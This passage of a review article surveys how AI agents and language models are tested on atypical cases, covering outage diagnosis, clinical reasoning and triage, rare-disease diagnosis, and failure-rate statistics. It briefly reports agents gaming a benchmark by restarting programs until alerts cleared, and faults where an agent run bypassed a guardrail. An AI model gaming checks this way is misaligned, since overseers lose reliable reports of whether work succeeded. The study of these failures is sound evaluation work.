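*Free to Look, Free to Reason* (Bi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) seems at first to show the opposite. It compares five published diagnostic agents, whose designers had fixed parts of the investigation in advance, with three simple set-ups. One gives the model a package of evidence and asks for an answer, another lets it query the data, and the third is Codex. On 90 incidents with three mid-priced models, including GPT-6 Luna and Claude Haiku 5.5, the simple set-ups named the right component first in 65% to 77% of cases, compared with 16% to 53% for the published agents. With the stronger GPT-6.1 Sol and GPT-6 Astra, Codex reached about 87%.

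A fixed procedure can lead an agent to the wrong cause. In one incident, a wrong setting cut off a shop's stock program, so it received no requests and reported no errors. The shopping-cart program reported many errors, including refused connections to the stock program. Codex compared all the components before and during the incident, found the refused connections and identified the stock program as the cause. FoA, one of the published agents, followed a procedure that didn't include reading the logs, and it identified the cart program instead.

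The comparison is a little unfair to FoA. Its original design relies on an alert that includes the type of fault to help it choose a procedure. Bi and colleagues withheld the fault type from every agent because it would have given away part of the answer. They also rebuilt FoA from its published description. The published agents all had some fixed steps and did worse, but the researchers didn't remove the steps from any one agent to see whether it improved.

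The two findings don't really conflict, because DiagGuard specifies what an agent must check but leaves it free to choose where to look, whereas FoA's procedure determines what the agent reads. Lu and colleagues also found that, without added checks, three free-ranging agents located the source in 78% to 80% of incidents, compared with 43% to 65% for the more constrained agents using the same model. Adding DiagGuard improved ThinkDepth.ai, one of the free-ranging agents, by 3.5 to 9.0 points. On this evidence, the best arrangement is a capable agent that chooses where to look and has to pass a few checks before it answers.

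Written advice that the agent interprets for itself has had mixed results. When Wang and colleagues gave three models general procedures drawn from past successes, Gemini 2.5 Flash improved from 53% to 61% on the booking site, but Qwen3.5-27B fell from 70% to 63% in the shop. An agent has to choose the right branch of a procedure before it knows the cause, and similar symptoms can call for different branches. Procedures helped complaint-handling agents more consistently, perhaps because customers usually say what kind of complaint they have.

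None of this directly shows what helps when several things fail together. Bi and colleagues excluded incidents with several faults. Their main measure, like that of Lu and colleagues, counts an incident as solved if the agent's first answer is any one of the true causes, so an agent could miss one of two causes and still get full credit. DiagGuard's final check might help more with concurrent failures than with single ones, because it could expose symptoms that the proposed cause doesn't explain, but that is a guess.

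### Limits of injected faults

Fault injection gives researchers a known right answer, which real outages often lack. It also restricts them to faults they have thought of and can produce on demand. The largest application in SREGym has 40 microservices, while big companies run thousands, so an agent working there has many more services that could be at fault.

Agents may also find traces of the injection. Artificial Analysis (2026) reports that models that investigate for too long tend to name the injection mechanism, or a symptom that occurred at the same time, as a cause. On the ITBench-AA test, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview averaged 83 turns per task and scored 30%, well below GPT-5.5, which averaged 31 turns. The scoring rules count the injection mechanism as a wrong answer, although in a sense it is what broke the system. Clark and colleagues hide the injection software from agents for this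 reason. They also test the live system after a repair, because in an older benchmark agents could "solve" 8 of 18 repair problems by restarting programs until the alert cleared.

More realistic tests are harder to interpret. *ORCA-Bench*, developed by Traversal with researchers at Cornell Tech and Columbia, has 1,079 tasks based on six days of records from a running test system. The best models identified the root cause only 25% of the time and gave an implausible one in up to 40% of incidents. Some tasks involve overlapping faults, but others begin with a vague report or an alert that arrives hours late, so the 25% figure doesn't show how much the overlap lowers accuracy.

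These studies also lack scores for human engineers on the same problems. Clark and colleagues suggest that an engineer would pursue several hypotheses at once where an agent settles on one. That may be true of a good engineer with enough time, but people under pressure also fix the first fault they find. Without a human comparison, we can't tell whether diagnosis scores fall on SREGym's new problems because agents handle them badly or because the problems are hard for almost anyone.

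## Clinical cases that do not fit the usual pattern

Researchers can compare models with people more easily in medicine than in outage studies, because doctors have long trained and sat exams on written cases that can also be given to a model. Most of the medical studies test a language model that answers questions rather than an agent that decides which tests to order, so they cover only part of what a medical agent would have to do.

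### Four kinds of unusual patient

A patient can differ from the usual picture in at least four ways:

- The disease is rare. A young man has burning pain in his hands and feet because of Fabry disease, an inherited disorder that many doctors never see.
- The disease is common but its signs are unusual. The 72-year-old woman in the invented example is having a heart attack without chest pain.
- The familiar answer is wrong. A patient on a blood thinner becomes drowsy, which usually suggests bleeding in the brain, but the notes say that this patient has no brain. (A few babies are born with most of it missing.)
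- Important facts are missing. A man with type 1 diabetes feels thirsty and sick, but nobody has measured his blood sugar.

A case can be of more than one kind. The woman with the heart attack has unusual signs, and a fact is also missing because she hasn't mentioned her aching jaw.

A disease that is rare in hospitals isn't necessarily rare in a model's training data. Journals publish case reports because the cases are unusual, so the training data may include many descriptions of Fabry disease. It probably includes far fewer accounts of heart attacks from patients who think they have toothache.

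### When the familiar answer is wrong

Bedi, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Fidelity of Medical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, tested whether models work out the answers to medical questions or recognise them. They took 100 multiple-choice questions from MedQA, a standard set of medical exam questions, and replaced the right answer to each with "None of the other answers". A clinician then checked that this was now the correct choice, which left 68 questions. The medical facts hadn't changed, so a model that had worked out the original answer should have found that it was missing.

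| | Original questions | Altered questions | Drop (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 92.6% | 83.8% | 8.8 |
| o3-mini | 95.6% | 79.4% | 16.2 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 88.2% | 61.8% | 26.5 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 92.6% | 58.8% | 33.8 |
| GPT-4o | 85.3% | 48.5% | 36.8 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 80.9% | 42.6% | 38.2 |

(The article's text and its table disagree about which of the three middle models had which drop. These are the table's figures.)

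DeepSeek-R1 and o3-mini, the two reasoning models, lost the least accuracy. With only 68 questions, the margins of error are wide, and DeepSeek-R1's true drop could plausibly be from 3 to 19 points.

The drops are consistent with shortcut learning, but no doctors took the test, and the altered questions may be harder for people too. Someone who knows the right answer can pick it from a list without considering the other options, but to choose "none" they have to be confident that every other option is wrong. Many exam questions also ask for the best next step, and a sensible student might choose the second-best step over "none".

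Nobody appears to have repeated this test on current models. The closest recent work, *From Small to Large* (Nananukul and Kejriwal, 2026), tested 14 models, including GPT-5.6 Luna and DeepSeek V4 Pro. It removed the answer choices instead of altering them, so the models had to write their own answers. Average accuracy fell from 82.3% to 50.9%, and two models specialised for medicine lost the most. Some of that fall must come from the questions themselves, because "Which of the following is the best next step?" can have several good answers when no list follows.

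Nananukul and Kejriwal also looked for signs that models had memorised the questions. They showed each model only the answer choices and asked it to reconstruct the question. The strongest models reconstructed about one question in four, but they remained accurate on the questions they couldn't reconstruct, so memorisation probably isn't the main reason for their high exam scores.

*Limitations of large language models in clinical problem-solving arising from inflexible reasoning* (Kim, Podlasek and colleagues, 2025) describes mARC-QA, a harder test of fixed habits. Its 100 questions are designed to exploit the *Einstellung* effect, in which a familiar way of solving a problem stops people from seeing a better one. Some questions contain a strong cue and a fact that rules out the usual answer, such as that the patient has no brain. Others give a laboratory value near the usual threshold for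 treatment, but that threshold doesn't apply to the patient. Fifty-three of the questions include the option to seek more information before acting.

Five doctors averaged 66% on the questions. The best models were DeepSeek-R1 with 52%, DeepSeek-V3 and Gemini 1.5 Pro with 50%, and o1 with 48%. One question involved measuring blood pressure on an amputated limb. o1 answered that special cuffs can measure blood pressure on the forehead, but no such cuffs exist. The models were also overconfident, often giving the same wrong answer each time a question was repeated.

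The doctors had two hours for 100 questions, or 72 seconds each, and they got a third of them wrong. The questions that were hard for doctors don't seem to have been much harder for DeepSeek-R1, so shared difficulty may not explain the model's errors. On the 20 questions that most doctors missed, the doctors' accuracy was 36%, compared with 73% on the rest. DeepSeek-R1 scored 51% on the same 20, which implies about 52% on the other 80, though 20 questions is a small sample.

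Kim and colleagues set out to mislead language models, so their results don't show how often such cases occur in a clinic. The models they tested date from 2024 and early 2025. Current models would probably do much better, but nobody seems to have published their scores.

### When facts are still missing

Doctors usually start with a differential diagnosis, a list of diseases that could explain what they know so far, and narrow it down as results arrive. *Large Language Model Performance and Clinical Reasoning Tasks* (Rao, Esmail and colleagues, 2026) tested 21 models on this process, including GPT-5, Claude 4.5 Opus, Gemini 3.0 Pro and Grok 4, using 29 cases from the MSD Manual, a medical reference work. Each case began with the patient's history and examination, followed by questions about possible diseases, tests, the final diagnosis and treatment, in that order. For each question, the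 model had to select every correct option from a list.

Models did worst on the differential diagnosis, where their failure rates often exceeded 80%, and best on the final diagnosis. Rao and colleagues counted any answer that wasn't completely correct as a failure, so a model could fail a question despite judging most of its options correctly. For example, a model that judges each of ten options correctly 85% of the time, independently of the others, would get all ten right only about 20% of the time (0.85¹⁰). The models' average accuracy over all questions was between 81% and 90% by a more forgiving measure.

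The gap between the stages remains when partly correct answers count. In a statistical model that adjusted for differences between cases, accuracy was about 21 percentage points lower on the differential diagnosis than on the final diagnosis. A gap is expected because test results have usually ruled out most alternatives by the end of a case. No doctors answered the questions, so the study can't show whether the gap is larger for models than for people. The researchers also left optional reasoning settings off, which probably lowered some scores.

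In those cases, the model received the next facts without having to ask for them. Braitsch, Schmalbrock and colleagues (2026), in *Information-seeking failures of large language models in agentic clinical reasoning*, made 32 models request them. Their test, OncoRounds, has 20 difficult blood cancer cases, each with three rounds covering the first appointment, the first week in hospital and the planning of long-term treatment. In each round, the model requests one item at a time, such as a blood count or a genetic test, then gives a diagnosis, discusses the alternatives and recommends treatment.

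Claude Opus 4.6 scored highest at 68.1%, and Llama 3.3 70B lowest at 40.2%. All 32 models were weakest at differential reasoning, averaging 43.6% compared with 66.6% for diagnosis. They could often name a likely disease without properly weighing the alternatives, which leads to errors when the patient has a different disease.

The models also stopped requesting information too soon. They obtained about 57% of the available information in each of the first two rounds but only 26% in the last, when they averaged fewer than two requests and often left unread genetic results that would have affected the treatment. Models that obtained more of the information tended to score higher (correlation 0.69). But stronger models may be better at both requesting information and diagnosing, so this is weaker evidence that missing information causes failures than the complaint-handling experiment in which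 agents improved when they received all the facts at the start.

When a model's first diagnosis was wrong or only partly right, its last-round diagnosis was still not fully right in 66% of cases. Recovery varied widely between models. Claude Opus 4.5 corrected all six of its early errors and Claude Opus 4.6 seven of eight, while Qwen3 Next 80B corrected one of 14.

About half of the diagnoses that were right at first also became wrong or only partly right by the end, but the last round required a much more exact answer, including the genetic subtype. Most of these models still named the correct general disease but missed a detail.

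A doctor who checked only whether a model's explanation sounded competent would have accepted many wrong answers. Braitsch and colleagues used a scale designed for doctors' notes to score the reasoning of the 17 models that displayed it in full. About 91% of the explanations reached the level that earlier research had proposed for high-quality reasoning.

### The ChatGPT Health dispute

In January 2026, OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health, a consumer service whose advice includes how soon to see a doctor. Triage is deciding how urgently a patient needs care, and under-triage is recommending less urgent care than the patient needs. Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues tested the service within days of its launch and found that it under-triaged 52% of emergencies (*ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations*, 2026).

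They wrote 30 scenarios in two versions each, one with only symptoms and history and one that added measurements such as blood tests. They then varied the patient's race and sex, whether the patient had trouble getting care, and whether a friend or relative had commented on how serious the symptoms were. This gave 16 variants of each of the 60 vignettes, and 960 responses in all. ChatGPT Health had to choose one of four letters:

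- A: stay at home and keep an eye on the problem
- B: get an appointment in the next few weeks
- C: get medical care in the next day or two
- D: go straight to an emergency department

The 52% comes from just four of the vignettes, which describe either a severe asthma attack or diabetic ketoacidosis, in which a lack of insulin makes the blood dangerously acidic. ChatGPT Health chose C instead of D in 33 of 64 responses, and 28 of the 33 were about asthma. In a separate set of 128 responses about strokes, severe allergic reactions and other textbook emergencies, it never under-triaged. It recommended more care than necessary in 65% of the cases that patients could have managed at home.

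Girish Nadkarni, one of the researchers, told reporters that the service handled textbook emergencies well but struggled when the right answer depended on how much time the patient had, according to OPB's *ChatGPT might give you bad medical advice, studies warn* (2026). OpenAI replied that the study didn't reflect how people use ChatGPT. Digital Health Insights reports the company's argument that people are supposed to have a conversation with the service and answer its follow-up questions, not rely on a single message.

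The study prevented such a conversation by instructing the service to use only the information in the message and to pick a letter even if it would normally ask a question. *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure* (Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues, 2026) examined how much this mattered. In its first experiment, which used its own asthma case, GPT-5.2 recommended emergency care in 4 of 25 attempts when it had to choose a letter and in all 25 when it could answer freely. Gemini 3.1 Pro recommended it in none of 25 attempts with the letter format and in all 25 with free answers. Two Claude models were right every time in both formats. An early version of the paper attributed the failures to the format.

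They then tested six models on the original 60 vignettes, and the result reversed. They used the original wording and a version rewritten as a patient might put it, and asked for either a letter or a free-text answer. The table shows how often the models' answers on the four emergency vignettes counted as under-triage:

| | Letter | Free text |
|---|---|---|
| Original wording | 17% | 35% |
| Patient's wording | 21% | 50% |

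Letting models answer freely made them look worse, although the format mattered less over all 60 vignettes, where accuracy stayed between 79% and 84%. With the patient's wording, every free-text answer that counted as under-triage was scored as C. For the diabetic patient without blood tests, the typical advice was to check blood sugar and ketones immediately, see a doctor the same day and go to the emergency department if the readings were high. This may well be good advice, but it doesn't fit any of the four lettered options. Fraile Navarro and colleagues have withdrawn their general claim that natural conversation restores the models' performance.

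A related paper, *Where Do Apparent LLM Clinical Triage Failures Arise?* (Fraile Navarro, Como and colleagues, 2026), looks for the effect inside three small open models. The researchers trained simple classifiers to identify emergencies from a model's internal activity. The classifiers separated emergencies from other cases almost perfectly in both formats while the model was processing the case description, but did less well just before the model chose a letter. This suggests that part of the problem arises when the model turns its internal representation of the case into an answer. However, the letter format lowered accuracy in only one of the three models and appeared to raise it in the other two, so it can't be a general explanation for under-triage.

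Looking at the four vignettes separately shows most clearly which parts of the original finding still hold. The table shows how many answers counted as under-triage. The ranges reflect disagreements between the two AI judges that scored the free-text answers.

| | ChatGPT Health, letter | Six models, original prompt, letter | Six models, patient's wording, free text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asthma, symptoms only | 15 of 16 | 8 of 12 | 12 of 12 |
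| Asthma, with measurements | 13 of 16 | 0 of 12 | 4–5 of 12 |
| Ketoacidosis, symptoms only | 0 of 16 | 0 of 12 | 6–9 of 12 |
| Ketoacidosis, with measurements | 5 of 16 | 0 of 12 | 0 of 12 |

The second row is the best evidence of a real weakness in ChatGPT Health. The measurements showed that the asthma patient was beginning to have trouble clearing carbon dioxide. ChatGPT Health mentioned this warning sign and then explained it away. The six other models chose the emergency department every time with the same kind of prompt, so the letter format can't be the whole explanation. A likelier one is that ChatGPT Health was running on a version of gpt-5-mini, a smaller model. (The six models saw only the basic variant of each vignette, so the comparison isn't exact.)

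The first row is much less clear. Three doctors on the original team independently assigned the emergency label, based on published guidelines. The doctor who reviewed answers for Fraile Navarro and colleagues did not think that label was the only defensible choice for a patient who could still speak in full sentences. If that doctor is right, many of the recorded failures weren't failures. Either way, 52% is a poor estimate of how often ChatGPT Health misses emergencies in general, because it depends so heavily on one asthma attack.

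Two other findings don't depend on those vignettes. In borderline cases, adding a comment from a friend or relative raised the share of changed recommendations from 3% to 13%, though nearly all stayed within the range the doctors considered acceptable. The service has a banner that links to a suicide crisis line. For one patient with suicidal thoughts, it appeared in all 16 responses when the message described only symptoms, but in none when the message also included normal blood tests, which had no bearing on the danger. The replication couldn't test the banner because it is part of the product, not the underlying model.

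Both sides agree that neither study tested a real conversation. More than a third of the free-text answers included a question for the patient, but the patient had no chance to reply. Fraile Navarro and colleagues propose writing the patient's replies in advance, so that every model receives the same facts in response to the same question.

Newer models still under-triage some patients. *Clinical accuracy, safety, triage, and test-retest consistency of general-purpose large language models* reports that ChatGPT-5.5 under-triaged 4 of 50 high-risk breathing cases, compared with 8 of 50 for Gemini 3.5 Flash and 11 of 50 for Grok 4.1. In *Single-turn emergency psychiatric triage across 15 frontier AI chatbots* (2026), the chatbots under-triaged emergencies 23 times and rated their confidence as high each time.

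### Strong results on rare diseases

Models now compete with expert doctors on published diagnostic puzzles. *Teaching large language models to reason like expert diagnosticians* (Buckley, Conci and colleagues, 2025) describes CaBot, an agent that searches the medical literature and writes a full discussion of a case. The team tested it on cases from a series that the *New England Journal of Medicine* has published since 1923, in which an expert explains how to reach the diagnosis. Five doctors read discussions of 31 cases, one by CaBot and one by the original expert, without knowing which was which. They identified the source correctly only 26% of the time, and they rated CaBot's discussions more highly for overall quality, justification, citations and engagement. This shows that the discussions were persuasive, but not necessarily that they were correct.

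A more demanding test used 72 referral letters to the Undiagnosed Diseases Network, a US research programme for patients whom other doctors could not diagnose. Using GPT-5.4, CaBot named the right broad category of disease in 69% of cases, and its first choice was correct in 49%. In 46 of the 72 cases, however, its answers were compared with the network's leading suggestion, which further evaluation had not yet confirmed. Some letters also mentioned the diagnosis as a possibility. In 26 cases where the letter didn't, CaBot named the right category in 38% and put the right diagnosis first in 23%, which is still impressive for patients who had already been through extensive testing.

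Specialised models also do well. Chen, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *A specialized reasoning large language model for accelerating rare disease diagnosis*, trained a fairly small model called RaDaR on about 49,000 published cases and 105,000 synthetic ones. They applied it to the records of 113 patients who had made several hospital visits before anyone suspected the right rare disease. For each visit, RaDaR listed up to ten possible diagnoses. In 61% of cases, the correct disease appeared on the list before doctors first recorded suspecting it, and in another 26% it appeared at the same visit. The average lead was just under two months. But every patient in the study had a rare disease, so the study doesn't show how many patients without one would have had unnecessary tests because of RaDaR's suggestions.

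Chen and colleagues also ran a randomised trial with 84 doctors from 28 hospitals, 76 of whom finished. Each diagnosed five rare-disease cases from their own specialty. Doctors who had RaDaR and the internet were 21 percentage points more accurate than those who had only the internet. This result is much stronger evidence of practical value than a model's score, because it measures what doctors did with the advice. But the trial doesn't show that doctors need a specialised model. On records from one hospital, RaDaR found the disease in 67% of cases and the general-purpose gpt-oss-120b in 62%, so doctors might have gained nearly as much from a general-purpose model.

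### Why published cases are easier than hospital records

The person who writes up a case for publication usually knows the diagnosis. They include the findings that matter, in a sensible order, and leave out most of the rest. Buckley and colleagues acknowledge that the journal's cases are highly curated. When a model reads one, the writer has already done much of the work that a doctor would normally have to do.

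*MIMIC-RD* (Eiz AlDin, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested five open models on 145 real patients with rare diseases, drawn from a hospital database. Each patient had an average of 128 recorded signs and symptoms but only about one rare disease. The models received the list of signs and were asked for the ten most likely rare diseases. The best model, Llama 3.3 70B, included the right disease 40% of the time and ranked it first 20% of the time.

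Most patients had at least one sign known to occur in their disease, whether or not the model found it, so missing evidence wasn't usually the problem. Models tended to succeed when many of the patient's signs matched the textbook description and to fail when few did. The signs of the rare disease were mixed with those of the patient's other conditions, and the models couldn't work out which belonged together. All five models are far behind current ones, so the 40% is out of date, but current models probably still have difficulty picking out a few relevant signs from more than a hundred.

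The form of the list may also have reduced the models' accuracy. When Chen and colleagues replaced patients' written records with lists of standard terms for their signs, RaDaR's accuracy fell from 67% to 35% at one hospital, from 73% to 29% at another and from 84% to 56% at a third. Such a list may show that a patient has a fever and a rash but not which came first or whether the patient started a new medicine before both. A company that builds a medical agent could easily lose this information when it converts records into a database.

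Published cases also tend to include the test that settles the diagnosis. When Chen and colleagues tested RaDaR on published cases, it listed the right disease among its top five in 70% of cases with the decisive evidence included, but in 43% with only the vague early signs. CaBot's designers found a similar pattern when they revealed the journal's cases step by step. After the first step, the model o3 had the right diagnosis somewhere on its list in only 27% of cases, and its accuracy had risen by 28 percentage points by the fifth.

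Memorisation seems to play a fairly small part in the models' performance on published cases. Some of these cases probably appear in the training data, but Buckley and colleagues found similar performance on cases too recent for the models to have seen. The results on exam questions that models couldn't reconstruct also support this conclusion.

A less obvious advantage is that a published case is likely to be rare in the first place. Suppose a pattern of signs occurs in 90% of people with a certain rare disease and 1% of people without it. In a collection of puzzles where one case in ten is that disease, a patient with the pattern has it with probability

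0.9 × 0.1 / (0.9 × 0.1 + 0.01 × 0.9) = 91%

In a clinic where one patient in 10,000 has the disease, the same calculation gives 0.9%. A model that diagnoses the disease whenever the pattern appears will therefore be wrong in the clinic about 99 times out of 100, even though it will do very well on the puzzles.

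## Testing an agent on cases it will rarely meet

A company that tests its agent on a random sample of cases learns mostly about routine ones. If 5% of cases are atypical, 1,000 random tests contain only about 50 of them. Even if the agent passes all 50, its true failure rate on atypical cases could be almost 6%.

### The rule of three

Suppose an agent fails on a share p of atypical cases. If the tests are independent, it passes n of them in a row with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. At a failure rate of 3%, for example, it would still pass all 50 tests 22% of the time. To get an upper limit with 95% confidence, testers look for the failure rate at which a perfect result would have only a 5% chance:

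(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n · ln(1 − p) ≈ −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so p ≈ 3/n. Statisticians call this the rule of three. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995) recommended it in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* to remind surgeons whose records showed no complications that their risk wasn't zero.

| Atypical cases passed, with no failures | Failure rate could still be | Random tests needed to include that many |
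|---|---|---|
| 50 | 6% | 1,000 |
| 300 | 1% | 6,000 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 60,000 |

A tester can therefore learn as much about atypical cases by choosing 300 of them as by running 6,000 random tests. The rule applies only when no test fails. A single failure in 50 tests raises the limit to about 9%.

The 1% limit also assumes that the 300 chosen cases represent the atypical cases the agent will get. Suppose the tester overlooks a kind of complaint that makes up a tenth of those atypical cases, and the agent mishandles it every time. The agent's true failure rate on atypical cases is at least 10%, even if it passes every test. Running 30 cases ten times each also doesn't count as testing 300 cases, because an agent that fails a case once will often fail it again.

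Dividing the tests among several kinds of case weakens the result for each kind. If an agent passes 30 tests of each of ten kinds, the upper limit on its failure rate for any one kind is about 10%. The limit for an equal mix of all ten is still 1%, but averaging the ten separate limits would wrongly give about 10%. *Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed* warns that combining such limits compounds their pessimism.

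Very rare failures are harder to test for. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) compares a model that behaves harmfully once in 1,000 tests with one that does so once in 2,000. The worse model is 77% as likely as the better one to get through 520 tests without a failure, so a clean result hardly distinguishes them. A test is far more informative if unsound models usually fail it and sound ones usually pass. If their failure rates are 90% and 10%, a single pass is as much evidence as about 4,400 passes on the first kind of test. This is a good reason to write demanding tests for a suspected weakness, although such tests don't measure how often the weakness will matter in practice.

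### Finding the cases in old records

*Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (Pan, Hong and Xie, 2026) recommends a method that engineers already use for machines. Testers list the ways a system can fail, with the causes and warning signs of each, and then concentrate tests where failures are most likely or most severe. A shop could start its list with complaints, reversed refunds, outage reports and cases that its own staff found difficult.

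Such records show what can go wrong, but the company can calculate a failure rate from them only if it also knows how many cases it handled. Pan and colleagues illustrate this with 479 occasions when self-driving test cars left autonomous mode. The manufacturers rank differently by total events than by events per mile.

The best catalogue of this kind for AI comes from Paul and Nandy (2026), in *Compound AI System Reliability*. They collected 150 incidents in compound AI systems, which combine a language model with parts such as a search engine and other software tools. Of these, 97 came from open-source projects and 53 from companies. Paul and Nandy sorted them into 23 kinds of failure:

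| Where the failure began | Incidents | A common example |
|---|---|---|
| Document search | 38 | An out-of-date search index |
| The model's output | 31 | False statements based on irrelevant documents |
| Tools | 29 | One slow tool holds up everything else |
| Coordination of the parts | 28 | Endless retries |
| Data passed between parts | 24 | A value changes type on the way |

In 51% of the incidents, the system kept producing wrong output while every health check passed. Companies took an average of 4.2 days to notice these silent failures, compared with 12 minutes for crashes. In one case, a scheduled job changed how a system indexed its documents but not how it encoded users' questions. The search engine then returned mostly irrelevant documents, and the model wrote fluent answers from them for nine days until a user complained.

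Paul and Nandy included only incidents with a known cause that affected users or alerted an engineer. This excludes silent failures that nobody noticed, so the true share of silent failures could well be higher than 51%. Paul and Nandy also injected a fault of each kind into a test system with six parts. Automatic quality checks between the parts caught 73% of the silent failures, but the system used older models, and the checks may catch more or fewer in other systems.

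Iannillo, Owotogbe and colleagues (2026), in *Tool-Calling LLM Agents Under Realistic MCP Faults*, based their tests directly on reported failures. They used GPT-4o to classify 57,240 discussions from 1,774 open-source projects that connect agents to tools, then injected faults in the proportions they found. About 70% of the reported failures were explicit error messages. With these faults, the average task-completion score of two of OpenAI's open models, gpt-oss-20b and gpt-oss-120b, fell from 8.08 to 3.23 out of 10. The larger model kept no greater share of its score than the smaller one.

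The two collections define silent failure differently, but a company that relied on the bug reports alone would probably write too few tests for it, because people report bugs they can see and reproduce. Iannillo and colleagues therefore describe their mix of faults as a stress test, not an estimate of how often each fault occurs.

### Variants that expose memorised answers

Testers can write several variants of each case on the list, as Choi and colleagues did for the broken chair. Some variants should change only details that don't matter, such as the customer's name, the product and the price in the case of Mei Davis's water bottle. These variants are no harder than the original, so an agent that passes the original but fails one of them may have memorised the original or depended on its wording.

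Other variants should change a fact that matters. For example, if the order's status is "pending" instead of "delivered", the shop's policy no longer allows a return. An agent that still calls the return tool is applying the familiar solution to a case it doesn't fit. These variants need more care because the new case may also be harder. A person should solve each one before the agent tries it, and the answer key has to allow for cases where the agent should ask for help.

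Rewording a task, the simpler kind of variant, can also expose weaknesses. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tested 15 models, released between early 2024 and mid-2026, on five rewordings of each task. Many did worse when only the wording changed, though the newest generally did somewhat better than the rest.

### One fault, then two

Testers can also inject faults into the same cases. Waiting for faults to occur in live use is usually impractical because many are too rare, too dependent on timing or too dangerous, as *When Messages Go Wrong* (2026) points out for faults in messages between agents. A sensible plan starts with a fault-free run to confirm that the agent can do the task. *When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate* (2026) adds one run for each suitable fault, chosen from nine types. Some faults, such as a timeout, clear up half the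 time when the agent retries. Others, such as a refused permission, never clear up, so the agent has to find another route or report that it can't finish.

How long a fault lasts may matter a great deal. Most of the models that Rabanser and colleagues tested coped well with tool errors that occurred with a probability of 20%. Performance dropped much more in the experiment by Iannillo and colleagues, perhaps partly because about 91% of the faults were permanent. But the gpt-oss models are also weaker than the best of the 15, so the comparison doesn't establish whether the duration of the faults explains the difference.

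Ten possible faults can combine in 1,024 ways, counting the case with no faults. Software engineers often settle for pairwise testing, which covers every pair of settings but not every larger group. This method relies on the assumption, stated explicitly in *TestifAI* (2026), that most failures come from only a few factors acting together.

For ten faults that are each either on or off, six runs are enough to cover all four on/off combinations of every pair. One run has no faults and the other five have six faults each. This works well for ordinary software but is a poor choice for an agent, because six faults at once would overwhelm almost anyone and a failure wouldn't show which pair was responsible. Testing each fault alone and each pair separately, plus one run with no faults, takes 56 runs per task. If that is too many, testers can start with pairs whose symptoms overlap, such as the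 full disk and the network fault.

Many tests leave out combinations of failures. *When Tools Fail* (2026) prevents interchangeable tools from failing together by design, and PlanBench-XL always leaves a working route. SREGym's composed faults are an exception, as is *MA-Mesh* (2026), which stops some agents, corrupts instructions, and corrupts messages between agents in the same run.

### Humanity's First Exam

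Testing an agent once on one version of a case can give a misleading result, even when the task is easy. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues at Google, 2026) measured this with 544 questions that most people find easy, such as how many mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions were grouped into 136 families of four closely related versions, and each of 18 models answered every question six times.

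The five best models were right 96% to 98% of the time on a single try. Kelly and colleagues also estimated how often each model would answer all four versions correctly on each of four tries, which takes 16 correct answers out of 16. The average fell to 86%. GPT-6.2 Astra did best on this stricter measure, with 92.4%. Claude Opus 5.5 scored 91.2% on single tries but 63.0% on the stricter measure.

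The stricter measure is the product of the four versions' pass^4 scores. Suppose a model answers three versions correctly all six times and the fourth five times out of six. Its score for the fourth version is C(5, 4) / C(6, 4) = 5/15, so it scores 33% for the family, although 23 of its 24 answers were right.

If errors were random, a model that was right 97% of the time would get 16 answers in a row right only 61% of the time. The best models did much better because their errors were concentrated in a few questions. Among the top 12 models, most question families with any error had errors in just one of their four versions. In one family, 15 of the 18 models got the same version of a spatial puzzle wrong. That version had 78 wrong answers in 108 tries, while the other three had 11 in total. A tester who had used only one of those three would have seen few errors.

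In 8% of the wrong answers, the model had answered a familiar version of the question or accepted a false premise. But 73% came from misreading images, which matters less for an agent that works with text and database records.

Kelly and colleagues kept only questions that at least one earlier model had got wrong, and the models worked without tools, so the 86% isn't an estimate of how reliable models are at everyday work. It also doesn't show that people are more reliable. People were right 90.8% of the time in a single attempt at the original version of each question, which is lower than the best models' single-try scores. Nobody tested people on the variants or asked them to repeat their answers.

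### Scores by kind and by harm

Test results should show which kinds of case went wrong and how much damage the failures did. Here is how an invented shop might report 300 tests, each run five times:

| Kind of case | Cases | Failed at least once | Most serious result |
|---|---|---|---|
| No rule covers the complaint | 100 | 9 | A customer with a broken chair gets no replacement |
| Two customers share a name | 100 | 2 | A stranger receives the refund |
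| Two tools fail together | 100 | 5 | A customer has to call again |

The second row has the fewest failures but probably deserves attention first. With two failures in 100, the true failure rate could also be as high as about 6%.

Rabanser and colleagues score harm by multiplying how often an agent breaks a rule by the average severity of its violations, which are weighted 0.25 for low, 0.5 for medium and 1 for high. An agent that commits low-severity violations in 4% of runs gets the same score as one that commits high-severity violations in 1%. Few shops would regard the two as equally safe, so it is better to also report the number of violations at each level. Rabanser and colleagues leave harm out of their overall reliability score for a similar reason, since good results on other measures could hide a rare disaster.

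### Finding the cause afterwards

The tester knows which fault was present in a failed test, but in live use somebody has to work it out from the records. In *When Agentic Executions Fail*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) tested whether language models can do this. Their test, AgentChaosBench, has 275 traces, which are step-by-step records of what the agents and tools did. The traces come from five applications in which several agents work together, for example to write a book or assess job candidates. They injected one of ten types of fault into each of 250 runs and left the other 25 alone.

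The best model, DeepSeek-v4-pro, ranked the right type of fault first in 24.8% of the faulty traces, compared with about 9% for random guessing. It recognised 22 of the 25 clean runs. Models nearly always had the right answer among their top three when a tool returned an error. But no model managed this in more than one of the 25 cases where a faulty run had bypassed a guardrail, a check that should have blocked a forbidden request.

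Giving the models a clean run of the same task for comparison helped with some faults but not with the bypassed guardrail, because the record showed that the check had approved the request, as it would for a permitted one. As with the hidden second reservation, a more intelligent model wouldn't necessarily do better, because it would also need to know what the policy forbids. Stronger models might do considerably better on other faults. Four of the five models tested were small, and nobody has reported scores for models such as GPT-6.2 Astra.

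The trace should record each step's outcome, along with the rule a guardrail applied and the facts it relied on, so that a reviewer can check whether the approval was right.

### Trial use and staged release

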